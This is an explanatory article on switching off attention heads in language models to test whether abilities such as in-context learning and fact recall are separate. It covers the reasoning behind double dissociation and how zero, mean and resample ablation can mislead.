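# Removing attention heads to test whether a language model's abilities are separate

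## What attention heads do and why researchers switch them off

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all such models use one design, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. An *attention head* is one of many small parallel units inside a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A model of moderate size has about a thousand of them. Researchers can switch off chosen heads while the model runs, a procedure called *ablation*, and measure which of the model's abilities get worse. They usually do this to learn what particular heads do. The same experiments also provide evidence about whether abilities that look different, such as recalling a fact and continuing a pattern in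 the prompt, depend on different parts of the network.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token for Llama 3, a family of models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) Meta has made public. A long word therefore often takes two or three tokens. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the smallest Llama 3 model in that paper, which has 8 billion weights, or "parameters", each vector has 4,096 entries.

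These vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer contains an attention block, which consists of several heads, and a feed-forward block. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vectors it receives, rather than overwriting them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running total the *residual stream* and treated it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, but it carries everything that one block passes to a later one. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

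The *feed-forward block* processes each position separately. It expands that position's vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the model's *neurons*. In OpenAI's GPT-3 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), each block has four times as many neurons as the original vector has entries. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each neuron detects some pattern in the preceding text and, when it fires, raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

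Attention is the only route by which a name at the start of a paragraph can affect the prediction at its end, because feed-forward blocks do not move information between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks transform it and often supply facts. An experiment that removes only heads leaves the feed-forward weights, where many facts probably sit, unchanged. This makes it less surprising if the model can still name capital cities afterwards.

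### One head, step by step

At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream by multiplying the stream with three learned matrices. They go by the names *query*, *key* and *value*. In the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters each of them has 128 entries, against 4,096 in the stream, so a single head works with a narrow slice of what is there. Stack the queries for all positions as the rows of a matrix Q, do the same for the keys and values to get K and V, and the head's contribution to the stream is

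softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V W_O

where d is the length of a query or key vector and W_O is a fourth learned matrix, which brings the result back to the width of the stream.

The product QKᵀ contains one number for every pair of positions: the dot product of one position's query with another's key, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing just because the vectors have many components. (Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large values would make the softmax's gradients tiny and so hinder training.) In models that generate text, a mask then removes every pair in which a token would draw on a later one. Softmax converts the remaining numbers in each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose the current position can draw on three positions and their scores are 2, 0 and 0. The weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and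 the head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions. Multiplying the mixture by W_O produces an update, which the model adds to the stream at the current position.

The query-key half of the formula determines which tokens the head attends to, and the value-output half determines what it outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the halves are separable, because once the attention weights are fixed, the effect of attending to a given token depends only on that token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives an example that involves both halves. When a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again, one kind of head, the induction head, attends to "cars" (the query-key half) and raises the score of "cars" as the next token (the value-output half). A head with the same attention pattern but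 different value and output matrices would attend to the same word and output something else, so a picture of where a head attends is not enough to show what the head does.

### Why one head can come out

In the original description of the transformer the results of all the heads in a layer go end to end into one long vector, which a single large matrix then multiplies. That makes the heads look thoroughly mixed. Elhage and colleagues showed that the mixing is only a matter of notation. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product becomes a plain sum:

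attention output = r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + … + r_H W_H

Here r₁ is the first head's mixture of value vectors, W₁ is that head's block of W_O, and H is the number of heads in the layer. Removing a head drops one term from the sum. The other heads in the layer compute the same results as before, all the vectors keep the same dimension, and the model doesn't need to be rebuilt or retrained. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) use this method in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* They set the output of the chosen heads to zero at every token and leave all other weights unchanged.

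In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the final score of each candidate token as the sum of separate contributions from each head in each layer, each feed-forward block, and the original token vector. This treats layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, as fixed. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head added directly to the score of "Paris".

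A head's direct contribution differs from the effect of removing the head. A head in the fifth layer, for example, writes into a stream that all the later layers read, so removing it also changes the later terms in the sum, some of them perhaps in ways that make up for the loss. Heads are independent of others in the same layer but depend on those in earlier layers.

In many newer models, attention heads share keys and values to save memory. Each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each head still has its own queries and its own output, so researchers can switch it off individually.

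### How many heads there are

Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that appears repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total, so one per cent is about ten heads. The table compares it with some larger models. The Llama 2 figures come from *Attention Satisfies* (2023), and the others come from the works already named.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | 1% of heads | Source |
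|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 10 | *Attention Satisfies* |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 16 | *Attention Satisfies* |
| InternLM2-20B | 48 | 48 | 2,304 | 23 | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 51 | *Attention Satisfies* |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 96 | 96 | 9,216 | 92 | Brown and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 161 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

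Most head-removal experiments use models from the upper rows of the table, which have public weights and at most about 20 billion parameters. Researchers need access to a model's internals to switch off a head, and the companies behind the strongest commercial systems do not give outsiders that access. Findings about what heads do therefore come mostly from small and medium-sized models.

### The abilities that researchers test

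A model does *in-context learning* when it uses material in the prompt to do better on what follows, without any change to its weights. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model that uses the repetition will continue with "sat on the mat".

*Few-shot accuracy* is the share of correct answers a model gives on a task that it sees only through a few worked examples in the prompt. One of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks uses prompts such as "grape shark: Foo, couch soldier: Bar, fig panda:". The right answer is "Foo", because that is the label for a fruit followed by an animal. The labels are deliberately meaningless, so the model can't have learned the rule from its training data and has to get it from the prompt. With ten examples, the intact Llama-3-8B answers correctly 99.4% of the time.

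*Stored knowledge* means facts held in the model's weights. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the answer, so a model that completes it with "Paris" is using a fact it learned in training.

Real tests seldom separate these abilities as neatly as the three prompts do. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 trivia questions with no reference text, to test its stored knowledge. It answered 64.3% of one set correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The examples probably helped by showing it what sort of answer was wanted, since they could hardly have taught it the answers to other questions. A few-shot trivia score therefore measures both knowledge and in-context learning, and if it drops after an ablation, the drop alone does not show which of the two the removed heads served.

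Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a second measure of in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The later token is normally easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, and the size of the gap (the *token-loss difference*) indicates how much the model gains from context in general. They chose this measure because it does not depend on which tasks are selected, but acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Two studies of "in-context learning" can therefore measure rather different things.

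### From missing heads to separate abilities

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", but the first removal studies mostly found that heads were expendable. According to Nguyen and colleagues, two groups reported in 2019 that they could prune many heads from a trained model with little loss of performance. Crosbie and Shutova cite a later finding that up to 70% of the heads in OPT-66B, a larger open model, could be removed with minimal decline on a range of tasks. The interesting heads are therefore the few whose removal seriously harms performance.

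Removing a few attention heads can severely damage one ability while leaving others nearly intact. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), Bair, Xu and colleagues searched six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters for the heads that mattered most to a given task. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing five of the 784 heads cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 60 percentage points, but lowered the average over four general benchmarks by only one point.

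Olsson and colleagues compared this kind of research to how neuroscientists learn about the brain by studying patients with an injury to one part of it. The comparison suggests that if removing a few heads makes one ability fail while others survive, those abilities may be separate inside the model.

There is some evidence that a model's abilities might be separate. Elhage and colleagues noted that each head works in such a small part of the residual stream that two heads can write to it without interacting, so the architecture at least permits separation. Experiments on neurons also suggest it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) disrupted the neurons most important to one task and tested the model on another, using 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks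 belonged to the same broad domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% when they did not. But these neurons were in feed-forward blocks, so the result may not carry over to heads.

Bair and colleagues also found heads that many tasks need, which they call universal heads. Removing just one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks, and often made the model repeat itself. The team filtered out these heads before measuring task-specific damage, so the clean result for mathematics applies only to the remaining heads. The mathematics heads are not a self-contained unit, since the model did poorly when the team kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others.

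Removing heads can even improve a model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves performance on a task. On SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, they raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions they had not used in the search. It would be odd to say that they had removed an ability, because those heads were interfering with arithmetic, whatever they contribute elsewhere. Heads that interfere with one another's tasks are not separate in any strong sense.

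Mathematics might also simply be more fragile than the other tasks, so that almost any well-placed damage would affect it first. One selective failure (a *single dissociation*) cannot rule this out. To rule it out, researchers need a second set of heads whose removal harms another ability but spares mathematics. The two results together make a *double dissociation*.

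## What single and double dissociations can prove

The reasoning behind double dissociation comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes what people can do. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to the physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if an injury can disrupt either one alone. Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear working definition in 1955.

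### Teuber's argument

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs Teuber's argument, which starts from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes people and animals worse at telling things apart by sight. Suppose the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch. Teuber thought this wasn't enough to show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because sight might just be more vulnerable than touch to damage there. He called that possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". To rule it out, he wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could no longer tell objects apart by touch but still could by sight.

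Experiments on rats give reason for caution about single dissociations. Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats lost their way in a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, regardless of which part, but coped with losses of up to 50% in a simpler maze. A 30% lesion would therefore ruin performance in the complex maze and spare it in the simpler one, though nothing suggests that the rats used different parts of the cortex for the two mazes.

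Two patients with memory disorders show what a second, opposite dissociation can add to the first. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. The accepted model could explain this if long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something more, which HM had lost. Another patient, KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material at a normal rate. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible. KF's results moved opinion towards a model with a second route into long-term memory.

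Davies treats double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence, which supports the theory of separate systems to the extent that this theory explains the results better than its rivals do. Teuber's description of it as "conclusive proof" goes too far.

### One shared resource can produce a single dissociation

The numbers in this table and the next two are invented. They are the percentages of correct answers on two tests before and after an experimenter removes a set of heads.

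| | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 90 |
| Set 1 removed | 40 | 85 |

The result in the table above could occur even if both abilities draw on one resource, spread over many heads, and A depends on it more. Suppose that for each 1% of the resource the model loses, A drops by one point and B by a tenth of a point. If set 1 carries half the resource, removing it lowers A by 50 points and B by five, as in the table. The table therefore doesn't prove that set 1 serves A and has little to do with B. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run, though both activities use the knee.

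In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice used the term *resource artefact* for a single dissociation that arises only because one task is harder than the other. One of his examples was a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't suggest a separate system for rare words, since they are just harder to read.

### What a crossed result excludes

Now let the experimenter restore set 1 and remove a different set.

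| | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 removed | 40 | 85 |
| Set 2 removed | 85 | 40 |

A single shared resource cannot produce these numbers if neither ability falls as the resource grows. Removing set 1 leaves an amount r₁ of the resource, and removing set 2 leaves an amount r₂. Ability A scores 40 without set 1 and 85 without set 2, so r₁ must be smaller than r₂. Ability B scores lower without set 2 than without set 1, so r₂ must also be smaller than r₁, which is a contradiction. This holds whatever the difficulty of the tests and the exact shape of the curve relating each ability to the resource.

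The comparison has to run down the columns. Shallice showed that opposite patterns along the rows are not enough, and Bates and colleagues illustrate the trap with two imaginary patients, one with 75% of some mental capacity left and the other with 30%. Suppose that ability A holds up well until about half the resource has gone and then collapses, while B declines in a straight line:

| | Ability A | Ability B |
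|---|---|---|
| 75% of the resource left | 88 | 68 |
| 30% of the resource left | 10 | 27 |

A survives better than B in the first row and worse than B in the second, so a bar chart of the two rows would look like a double dissociation. But both abilities are worse in the second row, as one would expect from more of the same damage. An experimenter could easily get this pattern by removing ten heads of one kind and fifty of another.

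Two abilities can produce a properly crossed result even if they share most of their machinery and differ only in a small part. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), gives the example of two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts. Each can digest what the other cannot, but it would be wrong to infer that the body has separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Both abilities may also use both of the damaged parts. If A relies heavily on the first part and lightly on the second, and B does the opposite, partial damage to each part will produce the crossed result.

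Chater also shows how backup strategies can mislead. Someone with an injured right hand can switch to the left for picking fruit but not for writing on a blackboard, and someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. The two injuries produce a double dissociation even though healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. Language models show a similar effect called self-repair, in which other components partly make up for the ones removed.

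A crossed result therefore supports only the conclusion that the two sets of heads matter in different proportions to the two abilities. It does not show that the abilities rely on separate components throughout. The lack of a double dissociation also does not show that there is only one system, because two separate systems can lie so close together that any damage affects both.

### When one dial moves two abilities in opposite directions

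The argument about r₁ and r₂ assumed that more of the resource never makes either ability worse. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected that this kind of assumption often goes unstated. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988), they argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. For example, if turning up a dial improves A and harms B, then damage that turns it down will harm A and improve B, while damage that turns it up will do the reverse.

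In a stricter pattern, *reversed association*, the two abilities move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) works out which assumptions each pattern needs. A crossed double dissociation rules out a single process only if both abilities improve as that process increases. Reversed association rules one out even if the process helps one ability and hinders the other, as long as each ability only improves or only worsens as the process increases.

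The invented figures meet the stricter standard once the intact model is included. Removing set 1 lowers both abilities, A from 90 to 40 and B from 90 to 85. Compared with the model without set 1, the model without set 2 scores higher on A and lower on B. A dial that trades one ability against the other could not produce both patterns. The five-point loss in the spared ability rules out the dial, assuming the loss is real and not noise. If the spared ability had stayed at exactly 90 each time, a dial with the intact model in the middle would still fit, provided each ability levelled off at 90.

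Even this test can't rule out a single shared setting if performance peaks at a middle value of that setting. Davies describes a simulation by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which one number multiplied the input to a network's hidden units, the units between input and output. They trained the network with the number set to 1. At lower settings it did better on new items than on exceptions to the rule it had learned, and at higher settings it did better on the exceptions.

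These assumptions matter in practice. According to Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018), most of the evidence that people have two systems for learning categories disappears under realistic assumptions, as does much of the evidence for two processes in reasoning. The assumptions also matter for language models. Nguyen and colleagues raised a model's arithmetic scores by removing heads, so we can't safely assume that an ablation only removes something useful.

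### Crossed results from networks without built-in modules

Some researchers tested the reasoning directly by damaging artificial neural networks whose design they knew. In 1995 David Plaut used a small network that had learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. One group of connections produced a first approximation of the meaning, and a second group, running in a loop, cleaned it up. Every word used both groups. Davies reports that removing 20% of the first group severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70% of the second group harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning, so concrete words benefited more from the clean-up stage and relied less on the first approximation.

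The network had no module for abstract words or for concrete words, but a neuropsychologist who saw only the scores might well have inferred both. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), replied that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two groups of connections do different jobs, and processing the two kinds of word depends on those jobs to different degrees. On this view, the double dissociation correctly revealed two distinct parts, and the mistake would be to name them after the words used in the test. That seems right, and it also applies to attention heads, which researchers often name after the task they used to find them.

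Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the loop did disproportionate harm only to concrete words. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more, so random damage to a single set of connections gave results in both directions. Their standard was lenient, though, because they counted any network whose error was larger for one kind of word than for the other, which is a comparison along the rows.

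Chance can also produce crossed results. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, then damaged it 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. The scores after damage formed a rough bell curve for each type of word. Some damaged networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse, although the damage was equally severe every time. Juola and Plunkett concluded that a double dissociation may be no more than two cases from opposite tails of a distribution. Part of the scatter probably arose because the intact network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so each additional error lowered its score on those nouns by 5% of the original.

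A later study by Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, which Davies discusses, found that strict double dissociations are rare. They made 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1% of the connections. They counted a task as spared if the network kept at least 95% of its original score, and as impaired if it kept at most 50%. There were 126 lesions that impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones, and only one that did the opposite. The chance that two lesions drawn at random form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. A researcher can find such a pair by searching through thousands of lesions, but almost certainly not by specifying two in advance.

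Davies uses this point to explain how a double dissociation can be good evidence without being proof. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more probable the result is if there are two systems than if there is one. In his example, which uses made-up probabilities, two patients show a double dissociation with probability 0.001 if one system does both tasks and 0.0255 if two systems do. Observing it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. If the patients' injuries are also known to be in different places, the factor rises to 50.5, because two systems in different places are the most likely source of such a result.

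HM and KF had different brains, so to argue from their cases we have to assume that their memories worked the same way before their injuries. Experiments on language models don't require this assumption, because a researcher can remove one set of heads from a model and the other set from an identical copy. The researcher also knows exactly where each set is.

Bullinaria's further reply to the simulations is that many of their crossed results come from networks that are too small. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single connection often contributed more to an output than the net total of all the connections, some of which cancelled one another, so losing one could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units this was rare. As networks grew, the double dissociations became single ones, with regular items more robust than irregular ones. Bullinaria accepted one exception, that general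 damage to a large network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect an item. Two tests that differ in several ways at once may therefore dissociate for a reason other than the ability in question.

Language models are much larger than these networks, but their size may not fully prevent extreme results by chance. Removing a random set of heads could give such a result if the set happened to include one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found.

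### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the chip, they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start each of three Atari games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game.

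If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the inference that each transistor is specialised for its game "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among the three games tested may well matter for a fourth. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, an earlier case study that lesioned a simple electrical system, similarly concluded that double dissociations typically will not reveal a system's modules even when it has them.

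The lesions did identify real differences in what the games required of the chip. But a game is a poor unit of function, since it uses many operations at once and shares most of them with other games. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions could have been more informative if they had been able to isolate one function, for instance by making the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. For language models, this favours narrow tests, such as copying random tokens, over broad benchmarks, and testing each supposed ability with several tasks that have little else in common.

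### Five checks on a claimed double dissociation

These objections suggest five checks for any claim that two sets of heads serve separate abilities.

1. The effects cross. Ability A is worse without set 1 than without set 2, and ability B is worse without set 2 than without set 1, by margins larger than sampling error. Two single dissociations along the rows do not meet this condition.

2. Random heads do not do the same. The experimenter removes equally many randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and repeats this often enough to see the spread of results. Matching by layer matters because heads in some layers, often early ones, do more general damage than others.

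3. The test tasks played no part in choosing the heads. If researchers pick heads because removing them lowers the score on a task, a low score on that task afterwards is no discovery. Fresh questions of the same type guard against chance, but only a different task can show that the heads serve an ability broader than the original test.

4. The spared task has room to move, and the model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before. A very easy test can stay near 100% while the model loses much of the underlying ability, and a score already close to guessing has nowhere to fall. The check on ordinary text matters because, as Teuber suspected of the brain, a large lesion may have a general effect that depends on its size as well as a specific one that depends on its location.

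5. The result recurs in other models and with other methods of ablation. A pattern that appears in only one model may be an accident of its training, and one that appears only when the experimenter replaces the heads' output with zeros may be a side effect of the zeros.

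## How a head is removed and what can mislead

In most head-removal experiments, the experimenter scores every head for some behaviour, ranks the heads, ablates the top k, and tests the model on the abilities of interest. A second run with k randomly chosen heads shows how much of the damage would follow from losing any k heads. Mistakes can enter at every step. The removal itself can mislead because there are several ways to switch off a head, and they sometimes give different results.

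### Scoring and ranking the heads

Researchers can score heads by observing what they do or by removing them one at a time. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, did both. They suspected that heads that copy repeated patterns make a model worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. To find these heads, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that followed it in the first copy. They then ablated each head in turn. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with 48 heads, removing the high-scoring heads improved predictions for one set of reading times. Results were mixed across other models, training stages and sets of reading times, and Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that they could not attribute the effect to particular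 heads.

Removing every head in turn takes a lot of compute. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of a model's size, and the compute for each test run grows in proportion to that size, so Olsson and colleagues estimate that the total grows as about the size to the power 1.33. A model ten times larger therefore takes about 21 times as much compute to test. They ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations, but only in small models. For larger models, it takes less compute to rank the heads by what they attend to and ablate only the top-ranked ones. The ranking is a guess about which heads matter, and ablating them tests it. Two rankings may also share some heads, which makes it harder to compare induction heads with function vector heads.

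The test itself can mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that were not induction heads seemed to *increase* in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, earlier text can help with more tokens, so the difference grows even though the model has not improved.

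### Choosing heads for comparison

A control with random heads, the second of the five checks on a double dissociation, needs many random sets. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, removing them would still do the most damage in one of every four experiments that used three random sets, and in one of every hundred that used 99. Small numbers of random sets also tend to miss the few heads whose removal does exceptional harm. A random set of ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B has only about a 1% chance of including any particular head.

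Each random set should also have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. For example, if four of the top ten heads are in layer 12, the random set should have four heads from layer 12.

Random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers are still an unequal comparison, because removing most of them barely affects the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control to study which heads take over when three particular heads are removed from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, in harm to the task and in how far their removal shifted the model's output. When the original three were removed, the method ranked the heads already known to take over close to the top, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5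 is chance. It scored 0.40 when the matched sets were removed, so the size of the damage could not explain the result.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed outputs

*Zero ablation* replaces a head's output with zeros at every position. It is simple and needs no other texts, but zero is an arbitrary value, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Suppose a head always adds between 4 and 6 to one entry of the residual stream. The later layers were trained with roughly 5 always present, so the 5 acts as a constant and only the variation around it carries information. Zeroing the head removes both the constant and the variation, and losing the constant is a much bigger change.

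A head that outputs exactly zero is also unlike anything that occurred in training. Softmax gives a head positive weights that sum to 1, so its output is a weighted average of value vectors, which is zero only if those vectors cancel out or are all zero. Training never adjusted the later layers to such an input, so their response may have little to do with what the head normally does.

Part of that response comes from layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect on the score of the correct next token when nothing else changes:

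change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. For example, a token might have a score of 15, of which the head directly contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.04, the score rises by 0.08, so a head that raised the score appears to have lowered it. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises under zero ablation in a head of Pythia-160M. They also examined the tokens to which another head in that model contributed most. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation, and 91% when they swapped in the head's output from another text.

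*Mean ablation* replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes whatever varies between texts, so the result depends on the choice of texts. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one of them, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to somebody, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over sentences that all repeat a name would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. They also kept a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

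Replacing a head's output with its average can also mislead, because the average may be an output that the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs +1 and −1 about equally often, its average is near zero.

*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on another input. This avoids the problem because the replacement is a real output, but it can add wrong information as well as remove the right information. A head that normally writes "Mary" might now write "Alice", which gives the model a false clue. The result also depends on which input supplies the replacement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacements from 15 other prompts for each test and found that individual swaps varied substantially, though their average worked well.

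A narrower version, *path patching*, changes only what one component passes directly to another. Wang and colleagues used it to separate a head's direct influence on the answer from its influence through other heads.

Names for these methods are not standard. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" to describe making a head spread its attention evenly, so that the tenth token gives a tenth of its attention to each of the first ten positions. The head's output still varies with the text, unlike in the usual form of mean ablation.

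### Freezing attention or blocking it

Removing a head can change where later heads attend. To exclude this effect, Olsson and colleagues ran the model twice. In the first run, they left the model intact and recorded every head's attention weights. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and forced all the heads to reuse the recorded weights. The ablation could then change later heads' outputs, but not their attention weights.

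In a model made only of attention layers, removing a head while keeping the attention weights frozen subtracts every term that passes through that head from the final scores, apart from the effect of normalisation. This is no longer true when the model has feed-forward blocks, because their neurons respond nonlinearly. Olsson and colleagues note that removing a head might shift a neuron's input enough to break the neuron, even if the head contributed nothing meaningful to its function. Conversely, a neuron that draws on two heads might function reasonably well with one. Freezing the attention weights also hides some contributions. If a head only helps a later head find the right position, removing it will seem harmless, because the recorded weights still direct the later head to that position.

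*Attention knockout* leaves the head in place and cuts only chosen links between positions. An experimenter can stop the last token from attending to a name at the start of the sentence by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the link gets no weight. The mask that normally hides later tokens works the same way.

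Softmax then redistributes the blocked position's weight among the remaining positions. Suppose again that a head's scores for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, which give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Blocking the first position raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, so the head outputs a full-strength mixture of two positions that previously had little weight. If the experimenter instead zeroed the first weight after the softmax, the others would stay at 0.11 and the output would be weak. Zeroing all the weights after the softmax, as Aoyama and Wilcox did, is another way to carry out zero ablation.

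Knockout cannot switch off a head completely, because softmax is undefined when every score is minus infinity. Also, even if the last token can't attend to the name directly, it may still get that information from a token in between that has already picked it up.

### When the methods disagree

An experiment that its author described on an online forum shows how much the choice between zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its average can matter. The author looked for the head that produced one internal feature of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The feature was a pattern of activity in the residual stream that usually appeared when a word came up for the second time. Setting the output of one head in layer 12 to zero reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head produced it. But replacing the same head's output with its average (mean ablation) raised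 the activity by 7%. Mean ablation of any single head in the layer changed the activity by at most about 14%.

The experiment does not establish that mean ablation was right. The author averaged over the same prompts used for the test, and all of them contained a repetition, so the average may have kept part of the signal that a word had occurred before. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over different sentences. The two methods also did not always disagree. When the author ablated a different head, another feature fell by about 30% under both. The author tested only one layer of one model and did not try swapping in outputs from other prompts.

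Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare the methods. They gave models true statements, each with a false twin that differed in one fact, and studied components whose output differed between the two. In place of "on" and "off", they measure an intervention by a dose λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter inserts, m is the midpoint between the component's outputs on the two statements, and Δ is its output on the twin minus its output on the original. In the invented example below, a component outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false twin, and its average over a reference set is 4.

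| What the experimenter inserts | Value | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 6 | +1 |
| The average | 4 | 0 |
| The output on the false twin | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

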